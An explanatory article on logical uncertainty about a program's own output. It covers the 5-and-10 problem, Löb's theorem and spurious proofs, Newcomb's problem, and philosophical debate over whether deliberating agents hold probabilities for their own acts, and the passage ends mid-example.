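# Logical Uncertainty About an Agent's Own Output

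## A program that must choose while holding its own source code

Logical uncertainty about an agent's own output is a problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose well. It concerns agents that are computer programs with access to their own source code. The code determines what such a program will do, so in principle the program could deduce its decision in advance. In practice it has to choose before it finishes deducing, and the usual methods for comparing actions then go wrong on the actions it does not take. Much of the work on the problem comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and from posts on the web forum LessWrong, where the discussion in terms of programs took shape around 2010.

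A very small example, which Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use, has two programs. A() is the agent, and it returns either 5 or 10. U() is the world, and it pays out whatever A() returns:

```
U():
    if A() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5:  return 5
```

U() returns the agent's utility, a measure of how good the outcome is for the agent, which here is in dollars. A() should obviously return 10. But it is hard to write a general method of choosing that A() could apply to any U() it appears in and that reliably gets even this case right.

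Most accounts of choice start from a function that takes an action and returns how good the result is, so the agent can pick the action with the best result. U() is not such a function, because it takes no input. Vladimir Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, points out that one can replace each call to A() in U() with the text of A(), after which nothing in U() looks like something the agent could change. The text of U() determines its only output. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, explain that evaluating an act the agent will not perform requires describing a world in which a deterministic part does something it doesn't do, and that nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to build that description.

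Nesov argues that A() still has something to decide, because its output can be settled without being known. A() usually cannot infer whether the sentence "A() = 10" is true, but it can make the sentence true by returning 10, and whatever the sentence implies about U() then comes true as well.

### Quining, and why A() cannot just run itself

The example assumes that A() contains a full description of U(), which in turn contains A(). It looks as though the text would have to be longer than itself. Programmers get round this with a trick called quining. The program stores a template of its own text with a gap in it, along with an instruction to fill the gap with a quoted copy of the template. In the programming language Python one line is enough:

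```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The string `s` is the template, and `%r` marks the gap (the doubled percent sign comes out as a single one). When the line runs, it prints itself exactly. A program can also use the reconstructed text in other ways, such as searching for proofs about it, and a template that holds the text of both A() and U() gives each program a description of the other. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that this works in any general-purpose programming language. The diagonal lemma is the corresponding result for formulas of arithmetic, and *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses "quining" loosely for both.

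A() cannot learn its output by running a copy of its own source code. The copy would start by running another copy, and so on, so no copy would ever return an answer. A step limit on the inner run would end this regress, but the inner copy would always stop before producing an answer, because a complete run of A() includes those steps and more.

More sophisticated prediction methods face a more general limit. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, considers deciders that must answer yes or no within a time T, where silence counts as no. Imagine a table with numbered rows for deciders and numbered columns for questions, and suppose that some method could fill in any cell within time T. Then one could build a decider that, given question k, uses this method to find the answer in row k, column k, and gives the opposite. This decider also finishes within T, so it has its own row in the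 table. But when given the question with its own number, it would have to give the opposite of the answer it gives. This is a contradiction, so any general method of predicting deciders must sometimes take longer than the deciders themselves. Lloyd concludes that simulating oneself is less efficient than simply deciding.

The limit applies only to methods that must work for every decider, so a particular program may still be able to predict its own output. For example, a program that counts to a trillion and then returns 5 takes a long time to run, but its source code allows a proof of a few lines that it returns 5. A() has its own source code and can search for a similarly short proof, and much of the trouble with self-knowledge starts when it finds one.

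### Logical omniscience and the 0/0 problem

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about what a computer will output when one knows its program. The input may depend on a coin toss that one did not see, and no amount of thought will reveal how the coin fell. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is odd or even, which one could work out by thought alone but has not. The second kind is logical uncertainty, which concerns facts that one has not yet computed or proved, even though they follow from what one already knows.

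Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about logical facts. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, because every sentence implies a truth of arithmetic. The laws of probability require that if X implies Y, then Y is at least as probable as X, so a reasoner must be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. A sensible person without a computer would violate these laws by giving φ a probability of about 10 per cent. The laws assume logical omniscience, which means that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed enforcing the inequality only once the reasoner has proved the implication, but that does not determine which probability to use until then.

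For digits of π, omniscience is at worst unrealistic. For one's own decision it does more damage. The sentence "A() = 5" is a fact about what a known computation returns, just like the sentence about the digit, so an omniscient reasoner who holds the code gives it probability 0 or 1. Say that A() in fact returns 10. To find out what returning 5 would be worth, the reasoner needs the probability of each payoff conditional on that act, and the standard definition of conditional probability yields

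$$P(U()=5 \mid A()=5) \;=\; \frac{P(U()=5 \text{ and } A()=5)}{P(A()=5)} \;=\; \frac{0}{0}.$$

The same happens for every act that the agent does not take. In general P(B|A) is undefined whenever A has probability zero.

A rule that picks the act with the best defined value returns whichever act the reasoner was already certain of, because only that act has a defined value. If the reasoner had been certain of returning 5, the rule would have returned 5, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer the 10.

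Replacing conditional probabilities with plain "if–then" statements doesn't help an omniscient reasoner either. In logic, an implication with a false first half is true whatever its second half is. If A() returns 10, then "if A() = 5 then U() = 5" and "if A() = 5 then U() = 1,000,000" are both true. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, gives an absurd example in which it is true that a different choice would have made Santa appear.

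A natural repair is to keep the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do, so that conditioning on an action never requires dividing by zero. Some philosophers deny that a deliberating agent should have probabilities for its own acts at all. Soares and Fallenstein think the repair solves only part of the problem. They describe an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays strike its hardware. The conditional probabilities are now defined, but given that the agent takes the best action, it has probably been damaged and ought to pay to have itself reset, so the best action looks bad. The estimate reflects what would cause the agent to take the action rather than what the action would achieve.

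### Two decision theories and Newcomb's problem

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it. In the notation above, the score of act a is the sum of u · P(U()=u | A()=a) over all payoffs u, which is undefined when P(A()=a) = 0 because the conditional probabilities are then 0/0.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. A common way to make this precise is to take a diagram of causes and effects, cut the links between the act and its causes, set the act to a chosen value, and follow the consequences downstream. This involves no division, so 0/0 cannot arise. But someone must supply a diagram in which the act is a single item, and Soares and Fallenstein object that an accurate description of a machine contains transistors and no such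 item. The place to cut is obvious in the five-or-ten example, because U() depends on the agent only through what A() returns, but it is much less clear in other cases.

The standard case on which EDT and CDT disagree is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A transparent box holds \$1,000, and an opaque box holds either \$1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor that is usually right has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both.

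Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calculates the expected values for a predictor of accuracy R. Under EDT, taking one box has an expected value of R × \$1,000,000, and taking both has an expected value of \$1,000 + (1 − R) × \$1,000,000. At R = 0.9, these are \$900,000 and \$101,000, and taking one box is better whenever R exceeds 0.5005. Under CDT, taking both boxes is better at any R, because the choice cannot change what the opaque box already holds and the other box adds \$1,000 either way.

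Slepnev writes the problem as a program, with 1 for taking one box and 2 for taking both:

```
U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if A() = 1, else 0
    return box2 if A() = 1, else box1 + box2
```

U() now calls A() twice, once for the prediction and once for the act. It returns 1,000,000 if A() = 1 and 1,000 if A() = 2, which one can prove from the text of U() without looking inside A(). CDT's verdict depends on which calls the intervention changes. If it changes only the second, taking both boxes gains \$1,000, but if it changes both, taking one box gains \$999,000. Nesov makes the case harder by replacing the first call with a different program that always gives the same output as A() but whose text does not resemble it. An agent that searched U() for copies of its own text would then miss the prediction, and would instead have to prove that the two programs agree.

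The usual statement of the problem doesn't specify whether the agent knows its own decision procedure and can deduce its choice from it, and this cannot be ignored when the agent is a program. Neal spells out the assumptions more carefully than most, in a list of thirteen conditions, but none of them settles this. The participants are human beings who know the whole set-up except the prediction. The closest condition requires that the probability of a correct prediction, given either one box or two, stay at R whatever the participant knows. A participant who could deduce "I will take both boxes" would violate it, since the probability of a correct prediction given one box would be 0/0.

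Neal's discussion of randomising shows that a little self-knowledge can change what EDT recommends in Newcomb's problem. Suppose half the participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell perfectly which group a person belongs to. By predicting the likelier choice, the predictor is right 80 per cent of the time. But a participant in the one-boxing group who knows all this, including their own group, can deduce that the million is already there. The prediction will be right if they take one box and wrong if they take both, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking the extra \$1,000. A verdict on Newcomb's problem for a program is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the program can work out about itself.

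### Peano arithmetic and Löb's theorem

*What a reduction of "could" could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) describes an agent that has the full source code of itself and of the world. The agent searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if A() = a then U() = u", and then takes the act with the highest utility it has found. Despite having the source code, it knows only what it has managed to prove. To predict what it will do, one needs to know what a formal system can prove about programs that use that system.

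The usual choice of system is Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. One can encode any text as a number, including programs and proofs, so a claim such as "A() returns 5" becomes a statement of arithmetic. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, stresses the distinction between "PA ⊢ φ" and "□φ". "PA ⊢ φ" is a statement about PA, made from outside the system, that φ can be proved from PA's axioms. "□φ", read "φ is provable", is a sentence within arithmetic meaning that some number encodes such a proof, and it can appear as a step in a PA proof.

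The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, in the chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency*, lists three facts about the box:

- If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ. (Checking a given proof is a finite calculation, and PA can do it.)
- PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). (One can join a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ and get a proof of ψ.)
- PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ. (PA can carry out the reasoning behind the first fact.)

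From these follows a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955:

**Löb's theorem.** If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

In words: if PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ", it proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if PA proves φ, then φ" only for those sentences φ that it proves anyway. This is surprising because anyone who trusts PA accepts the implication for every φ, and the implication seems to give no evidence for φ itself. For example, if PA does not prove the twin prime conjecture, then it does not prove "if PA proves the twin prime conjecture, the conjecture is true" either. When φ is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, the implication amounts to "PA does not prove 0 = 1", which means that PA is consistent. So if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. An agent that reasons in PA therefore cannot assume, within PA, that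 whatever it proves is true.

The proof adapts a well-known paradox about the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". If the sentence is true, then the conditional it states holds and its condition is met, so Santa exists. This reasoning establishes the sentence itself, so the sentence is true and Santa exists. Löb's argument replaces "true" with "provable". The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to □S → φ. If S is provable, then so is □S → φ, and by the third fact so is □S, so φ is provable. PA can prove this implication itself, so PA ⊢ □S → □φ. Together with the assumption □φ → φ, this lets PA prove □S → φ, which is equivalent to S. Since PA proves S, it also proves □S, and φ follows from □S and □S → φ.

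The theorem means that a program's search for a proof of a statement can make that statement true. Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect, and each does better by defecting whatever the other does. FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, mutual defection seems as consistent as mutual cooperation, because each program cooperates only if the other provably does. But PA proves from the code that if there is a proof of cooperation, FairBot finds it and cooperates. This is □φ → φ, where φ is "FairBot cooperates with FairBot", so by the theorem PA proves φ, and the two programs cooperate.

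A program that has to stop can only search proofs up to some length. Versions of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs give the same result once the limit is large enough, though Levine lists it as an open problem how much longer the proof of φ may have to be than the proof of □φ → φ. The theorem can lead to bad outcomes as well as good ones. Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent which searches for proofs about the 5 and the 10 can use the theorem to prove that taking the 10 would pay nothing, and so take the 5.

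## Probabilities for one's own acts while deciding

The division by zero in EDT comes from an agent's certainty about its own act. Philosophers disputed whether a deciding agent should have probabilities for its own acts at all well before the discussion turned to programs. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that it should not. Isaac Levi came to agree, and coined the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) distinguishes two forms of the claim. The weak thesis is that an agent gives none of its options a probability of 0 or 1 while choosing, and the strong thesis is that it gives them no probabilities at all. Most defenders apply both only to the acts under deliberation, so an agent may still predict what it will do next week, or what other people will do.

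If the weak thesis holds for A() in the five-or-ten example, then P(A()=5) lies strictly between 0 and 1, so every ratio that EDT needs is defined. If the strong thesis holds, A()'s acts have no probabilities to divide by, so the ratio is undefined even for the act that A() goes on to take. EDT would then need conditional probabilities that are not defined as ratios.

### Bets on one's own acts

A standard way to measure someone's probability for an event is to find which bets on it they consider fair. A bet has a price, which the buyer pays, and a stake, which the buyer receives on winning. If someone is equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays 200 if it rains, at a price of 90, their betting rate for rain is the price divided by the stake, 90/200, and their probability for rain is 0.45.

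Spohn objects that bets do not reveal an agent's probabilities when they are on the agent's own acts. In Rabinowicz's example, act A is worth 4 less to the agent than act B. Someone offers a bet on A with a price of 10 and a stake of 15. The net gain of 5 more than makes up for the 4, so the agent buys the bet and does A. If the price is instead 4 and the stake 6, the ratio of price to stake is still 2/3, but the net gain is only 2, so the agent declines the bet and does B. The choice depends on the difference between stake and price, which adds to the payoff of A. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, put this more generally. Suppose A is worth V to the agent, and a side bet pays γ if the agent does A and δ if it does not. With the bet, the two acts are worth V + γ and δ; without it, they are worth V and whatever the agent has already. None of these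 values depends on the agent's probability of doing A, so the choice among them cannot reveal that probability.

In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) draws a stronger conclusion from the same kind of bet. In terms of the 5 and the 10, suppose the agent prefers the 10 and is offered a bet that pays S if it takes the 10. It can combine either act with accepting or refusing the bet. Even if the bet's price is as high as S, the agent loses nothing by accepting it and taking the 10, because it gets S back. Its betting rate for taking the 10 is therefore 1. If betting rates are probabilities, the agent is certain that it will take the 10. But Levi holds that an act is open to an agent only if the agent regards it as a serious possibility, so taking the 5 is no longer an option. The same reasoning applies to every decision, so a principle of rational choice would never have an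 inferior option to rule out. Levi does not call this a contradiction, but he thinks nobody should accept it, and he avoids it by denying that the agent has probabilities for its options.

Rabinowicz replies that willingness to do two things together does not imply willingness to do one of them alone. A driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but will not accelerate if unsure of swerving. Likewise, an agent with any doubt about whether it will take the 10 should not pay S for a bet that can return at most S. Levi answers that the agent in the example can have no such doubt, because taking the 10 with the bet is one of its options, and an act is an option only if choosing it is enough to bring it about. An agent that considers the bet separately is predicting its act and has stopped deliberating about it.

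Levi is right about the case as he describes it. But the price the agent will pay then reflects its intention, and Levi accepts that this price does not reveal how strongly the agent believes it will do the act. Both sides therefore agree that bets fail to measure that belief here. Rabinowicz concludes that an agent's probabilities can differ from its betting rates. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, agrees, and gives an example that involves no choice between acts. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. But if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying about it, so the bet would change the probability it was supposed to measure.

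Rabinowicz also describes a bet that would avoid the problem. The agent commits to a bet on A with price C and stake S before learning whether it will buy or sell. Buying has an expected gain of P(A)S − C, and selling has an expected gain of C − P(A)S. If the agent knows nothing about which side it will get and judges the offer by the lower expected gain, it accepts only if neither gain is negative, which means that P(A) = C/S. Since it does not know its side, the commitment gives it no reason to do A or to avoid it. Rabinowicz admits that such complete ignorance is rare.

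The difficulty of measuring these probabilities largely disappears when the agent is a program. If A() computes and stores a probability for the sentence "A() = 5", anyone with access to its memory can read the number without offering a bet.

Levi's argument about options has more force, because it concerns certainty and a program may be able to prove things about itself. Hájek replies that an agent can be certain of choosing rationally without being certain which act is rational, and may deliberate to find out. Likewise, A() might prove from its code that it returns whichever number it finds better, and still have to finish the comparison to learn which one that is. Levi could stipulate an ideal agent that sees the answer at once, but Hájek objects that such an agent has nothing to deliberate about. Levi's argument therefore works best against a logically omniscient program.

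### Whether act probabilities have a use

Spohn's other, simpler argument is that probabilities for acts play no part in an agent's choice, so there is no point in attributing them to the agent. The agent compares its acts by what they would lead to and how much it likes the results, then does the one it likes best, however probable that act was. Levi agrees that an agent could have such probabilities, but calls them a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

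The argument is nearly correct for EDT. In P(U()=u | A()=a), the probability of the act is the denominator and also a factor of the numerator, so doubling it without changing the relative likelihood of the act's outcomes leaves the result unchanged. However, the conditional probability is undefined if the act has probability zero, so Hájek points out that EDT, as Richard Jeffrey formulated it, does require probabilities for acts.

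Rabinowicz asks why an agent should discard probabilities for its own acts if they do no harm, particularly if it had good evidence for them before it began to deliberate. They may even help, since the agent can save effort by spending little time on unattractive options it is unlikely to choose, which is useful for a program with a limited number of steps. But it is harder to accept that these probabilities do no harm in programs, because assigning an act probability 0 removes its value from the calculation, and assigning it a very small probability can distort that value, as in Soares and Fallenstein's cosmic ray case.

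Giving up act probabilities also has a drawback, because the agent must then give up probabilities for other events linked to its acts. Hájek imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, when his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no probability for going to Iraq, he can have none for her worrying, since the two would have to be equal. He also can't have a probability for the choice of a twin whom he expects to choose as he does. In the five-or-ten example, U() returns 10 exactly when A() does, so a program that obeyed the strong thesis could have no probability for its own payoff, or for the output of any program it knew would agree with it.

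Newcomb's problem shows how a gap can close without anyone intending it. Suppose that an agent thinks the prediction will match its act with probability 0.9, whichever act it takes, and also that its act will match the prediction with probability 0.9, whatever the prediction is. Let p be the probability that it takes one box and q the probability that the predictor expects this. Two equations that Rabinowicz gives for the general case then become

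$$p = 0.9q + 0.1(1-q), \qquad q = 0.9p + 0.1(1-p),$$

and their only solution is p = q = 0.5. The agent has a probability for its own act after all. Levi infers that Newcomb's problem, as people usually describe it, is not a proper decision problem. Rabinowicz's answer is that EDT uses only the probabilities of predictions given acts. An agent that has those, and none for acts given predictions, can keep the gap.

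### The first-person standpoint

Other arguments for the strong thesis appeal to what it is like to decide. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, a reply to Hájek in the same volume, complains that his examples, such as choosing red or white wine with dinner, are too easy to show this. Vavova compares two people considering a marathon. The first has kept about 30 per cent of past exercise resolutions. The second would certainly keep up the training but has only a 30 per cent chance of winning a required place in a lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the first runner would be wrong to treat the 30 per cent like the odds in a lottery, because keeping up the training is up to the runner, and thinking otherwise may bring about the failure. Vavova does not conclude that the runner should have no probability. Someone who wants to stop smoking should know how often people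 fail, if only to arrange for support. Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction, but leaves open how to express this formally.

This criticism depends on effort and resolve, and A() needs neither, since returning 10 is no harder for it than returning 5.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, think that much of the dispute is about words. Hájek had objected that, on the strong thesis, an agent's probabilities for its acts vanish when it starts deliberating and reappear when it stops, without evidence to justify either change. Liu and Price reply that something similar happens whenever a thinker takes time to revise an opinion. Miss Marple was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is now walking in the garden thinking it over. One person can say that her probability is still 75 per cent, because she remembers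 the figure, and another that she has none until she comes back inside, without disagreeing about the facts.

Liu and Price find a deeper reason for the strong thesis in the work of the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks me whether I believe it is raining, I look at the weather, not at my state of mind. If someone asks me what I am about to do, I normally answer by considering what to do. While I am deciding, the question of what I will do becomes the question of what I should do, and evidence about my habits does not address that question. Liu and Price allow that a person might carry a phone that predicts their choices from past behaviour. The person and the phone together would then have a probability for the act. But the phone does not share responsibility for the decision, and on Moran's conception it is not part of the agent.

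A program can contain the equivalent of the phone as a subroutine, and its code determines whether the step that picks an action uses the subroutine's output. Once that is specified, it matters little whether the subroutine's number counts as a credence. Moran's argument does not show that the number is missing or that using it would be harmless.

One obstacle to self-prediction does not depend on a first-person standpoint. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, gives an argument much like Lloyd's about an agent that predicts its own act and is inclined to do the opposite. Such an agent cannot both predict its act correctly and do the opposite of what it predicts. The chicken rule uses the same defiance as a formal way to keep a choice open. Under this rule, an agent immediately takes any act that it has proved it will not take. Other designs instead require the agent's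 self-predictions to be accurate.

### Conditional probability without division

One can also keep the agent's certainty and change the definition of conditional probability. Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi took P(B|A) as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. Liu and Price point out that Frank Ramsey had already written in 1929 of having a degree of belief in q given p without any definite degree of belief in p. Hájek also prefers this approach but rejects the strong thesis, so one can adopt the approach without taking a side in the dispute.

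Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, state the axioms. In words, they are:

- Any event has probability 1 given itself.
- Given a fixed condition, the probabilities of events that exclude each other add up. (The exception is a condition that gives everything probability 1.)
- The probability of A and B given C is the probability of A given B and C, times the probability of B given C.

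When B has positive probability given C, one can rearrange the third axiom into the familiar ratio. When B has probability zero given C, the probability of A given B and C is now defined, but the axiom does not constrain it, because both sides of the equation are zero whatever its value.

Suppose an agent is certain it will take the 5, and it distinguishes three cases: it takes the 5 and gets 5, it takes the 10 and gets 10, or it takes the 10 and gets nothing. The first case has probability 1 and the other two have probability 0. Let q be the probability of getting 10 given that the agent takes the 10. Because taking the 10 has probability 0, the axioms allow any q from 0 to 1. The conditional expected utility of taking the 10 is 10q. If q = 1, this is 10, so the agent takes the 10 and was wrong to be certain. If q = 0.2, it is 2, so the agent takes the 5 as it expected and never sees anything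 that conflicts with its beliefs.

The axioms do not require a reasoner to keep the text of U(), which pays 10 for a 10, while setting aside the text of A(), though that is the obvious way to justify q = 1. They do not even permit it for a logically omniscient reasoner, because A() cannot consistently return anything other than what it does return. The condition "A() = 10" is then a contradiction. By the first axiom, a contradiction has probability 1 given itself, which is possible only under the exception in the second axiom, so everything has probability 1 given that condition. Taking the 10 would be certain to pay 10 and also certain to pay nothing, which is the same problem that arises with "if–then" statements.

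Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, use conditional probabilities of this kind for beliefs about which causal theory is true, and define them only for non-contradictory conditions. In their model, the values that depend on probability-zero conditions do not affect what the agent does now. The agent uses them only if it observes something that its present beliefs rule out, and a wrong belief about an untaken act may never lead to such an observation. Their example is a tribe that performs a ritual before every sunrise because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. The tribe has never missed a day, so every sunrise has fit its theory.

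### Act probabilities that change during deliberation

In a model that Brian Skyrms published in 1990, deliberation consists largely of changing one's probabilities for one's own acts. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, sets out the procedure. At each stage t the agent has a probability P and an expected utility U for every act. It averages the utilities, weighted by the probabilities, to get the value of its present situation, U(T). It then makes acts that are better than this average more probable and worse acts less probable, for instance by the rule

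$$P_{t+1}(A) = P_t(A)\,\frac{U_t(A)}{U_t(T)},$$

where all utilities are positive. If the agent starts with probability 0.5 for each of the 5 and the 10, the average is 7.5, and the probability of the 10 rises to 0.67. The next two values are 0.8 and 0.89. The agent has made up its mind when the probabilities settle.

The changing probabilities matter when an act is evidence about something that affects its own result. Joyce uses an example from Andy Egan called Murder Lesion. You have a gun aimed at King Alfred. Killing him is worth 10, missing him is worth −10 because he will have you tortured, and not shooting is worth 0. Thirty per cent of people have a brain lesion that makes them miss. Seventy per cent of those with the lesion shoot, compared with 10 per cent of those without it. At first your probability of having the lesion is 0.3, so CDT values shooting at 10 − 20 × 0.3 = 4, and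 you lean towards it. But leaning towards shooting is evidence of the lesion, whose probability among people who shoot is 0.75. As you take this into account, the value of shooting falls and you lean back towards not shooting. Your deliberation settles when the lesion has probability 0.5 and both acts are worth 0.

Joyce thinks that CDT permits either act at that point, and that nobody should act on the earlier figure of 4, because it left out available evidence about what shooting would cause. In the 1980s, Ellery Eells defended EDT with a related appeal to self-knowledge. He argued that once an agent knows the beliefs and desires that incline it towards an act, the act gives no further evidence about a hidden cause of those inclinations.

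How an agent should learn from its own inclination is less clear. It ends with a probability of 0.6 for shooting if it holds fixed how likely the lesion is given each act, and 0.4 if it holds fixed how likely shooting is with and without the lesion. Joyce leans towards the second method but has no decisive argument against the first.

Joyce also thinks that beliefs about one's own decisions differ from other beliefs because they can be self-fulfilling. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce (2007) says that a deliberating agent can create evidence about its acts that outweighs any earlier correlation. This explains how an agent may reasonably become confident that it will take the 10 without observing anything new. But it would equally support confidence that it will take the 5, since that belief can also be self-fulfilling. Something other than the evidence has to favour the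 10, and in Skyrms's model it is the estimate of what each act is worth.

The model takes those estimates as given. If the agent wrongly values taking the 10 at 1, the same rule lowers the probability of that act from 0.5 to 0.17, then to 0.04 and then to 0.008. An act that starts at probability zero stays there even if its estimate is correct, because the rule only multiplies probabilities.

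## How a proof search can lead an agent to the worse action

In Skyrms's model a wrong estimate can lead an agent to the 5, but the model does not explain how the agent came by that estimate. An agent that acts only on proofs might seem safe from such errors, because PA proves only truths. Yet a valid proof can lead an agent to the 5 as well. Demski and Garrabrant show this with the following agent, in the world where U() pays out whatever A() returns:

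```
A():
    spend some time searching for proofs of sentences of the form
        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
    if the search finds a proof with x > y: return 5
    else: return 10
```

The numbers x and y range over 0, 5 and 10. A() returns 5 if it searches for long enough. This is surprising because the 10 pays more, so one would expect the search to find no such proof and A() to return 10 by default.

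### The derivation by Löb's theorem

Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". Assume for now that the search has no limit, so that A() finds a proof of P if there is one.

1. Suppose that PA proves P.
2. Then A() finds a proof with x = 5 and y = 0. Since 5 is more than 0, A() returns 5.
3. U() returns whatever A() returns, so U() = 5, and the first half of P is true.
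4. A() has not returned 10, so "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" has a false first half. An implication with a false first half is true, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. Therefore, if PA proves P, then P is true. This reasoning uses only the text of the two programs, and PA can carry it out, so PA ⊢ □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ P.
7. A() finds the proof and returns 5.

The argument starts by supposing that P is provable, but the proof that A() finds does not assume this, so the argument is not circular. That proof follows the proof of Löb's theorem, with P in place of φ, and so begins from a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to "if S is provable, then P".

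Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. A() takes the 5 because it can prove that taking the 10 would pay nothing, and it can prove this only because it takes the 5. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the trouble that such proofs cause for UDT. (UDT stands for updateless decision theory, which Slepnev's proof-searching agents were meant to make precise.)

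*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, a LessWrong post, simplifies the example. An agent can drink coffee, which is worth 1, or do something disastrous, which is worth −100. Its rule is to do the disastrous thing if it can prove that it will, and otherwise to drink coffee. A proof that it will do the disastrous thing would cause it to do so, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and the agent acts on it. The rule is bad because a proof that one will do something is no reason to do it. The post argues that A() implicitly contains the same rule. If A() can prove that it will take the 5, it can prove P in a few more lines, so it takes the 5.

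### Why nothing in the proof is false

A() and U() both return 5, so P, the sentence PA proved, is true. PA can also prove "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" from the text of U(). This does not contradict P, because the two sentences together imply only that A() does not return 10, which is true. Once PA has proved that A() does not return 10, it can prove "if A() = 10 then U() = x" for any payoff x, including a million.

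A() errs by treating "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" as a statement of what taking the 10 would achieve, when it means only that A() = 10 and U() ≠ 0 are not both true. A comment under *What a reduction of "could" could look like* made this point in 2010. The agent in that post collects proofs about every act and takes the one with the best proved payoff. Because the "if" part is true for the act it takes, the agent gets the payoff it proved. According to the comment, this does not show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and rating the agent's beliefs by their truth would not expose the error. If act 1 pays 1,000 and act 2 pays 5, an agent that is 99 per cent sure that act 1 pays 1 will take act 2. Its belief "if I take act 1, I get 1" then counts as true because it did not take act 1.

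A longer search only makes A() more likely to find the spurious proof, so more thinking does not correct the error. Some doubt about the situation may not help either. Demski and Garrabrant note that if an agent is 95 per cent sure it faces this choice, the same proof can still work for the case in which it does.

### The default act and the order of search

A() takes the 5 because it returns 5 if it finds a proof and 10 by default. An agent with these roles swapped, which returns 10 if it can prove that the 10 is better and 5 otherwise, takes the 10. But it would also take the 10 if U() paid 10 dollars for returning 5 and 5 dollars for returning 10, because it could prove that returning 10 leads to 5 dollars and returning 5 leads to nothing. Both agents take the non-default act, whether or not it is better.

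*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a discussion on LessWrong, objects that a lopsided agent that acts only on a proof of P itself is not trying to maximise utility but has been hard-coded to look for one arbitrary sentence. The objection is fair for that version, but lopsidedness can have a sensible purpose. Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, observes that a realistic agent usually cannot find the best act, let alone prove that it is the best. It might instead keep a fallback act and depart from it only if it proves that some other act is better. Fallenstein calls this a "meliorizer". If the fallback is to take the 10, the meliorizer can prove that taking the 10 yields only 1, and so take the 5.

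A satisficer avoids the problem. It takes an act once it has proved that the act leads to at least some fixed utility, such as 7. It never compares acts, so it needs a proof only about the act it takes. The proof shows that if the agent takes the act, it gets at least 7. Since the agent does take the act, it must get at least 7. No such proof could lead it to take the 5, because it would then get only 5 and PA would have proved a falsehood. The drawback is that someone must choose the threshold. With a threshold of 4, both acts qualify, and the agent may take the 5 after correctly proving that doing so yields at least 4.

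Demski and Garrabrant also consider a more even-handed agent, which looks for any proof of what the two acts pay and takes the act that comes out better in the first proof it finds. A proof of P may exist without determining what this agent does, because the agent may find another proof first. If it tries short proofs before long ones, it takes the 10. The proof that taking the 5 pays 5 and taking the 10 pays 10 is shorter, because it needs only the two lines of U(). The spurious proof has to include a description of A() and its search, the construction of the sentence S, and an argument about what PA can prove.

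This advantage depends on how simple U() is. Slepnev considers a world with a long computation before the better payoff:

```
U():
    if A() = 5: return 5
    run a long and complicated computation
    return 10
```

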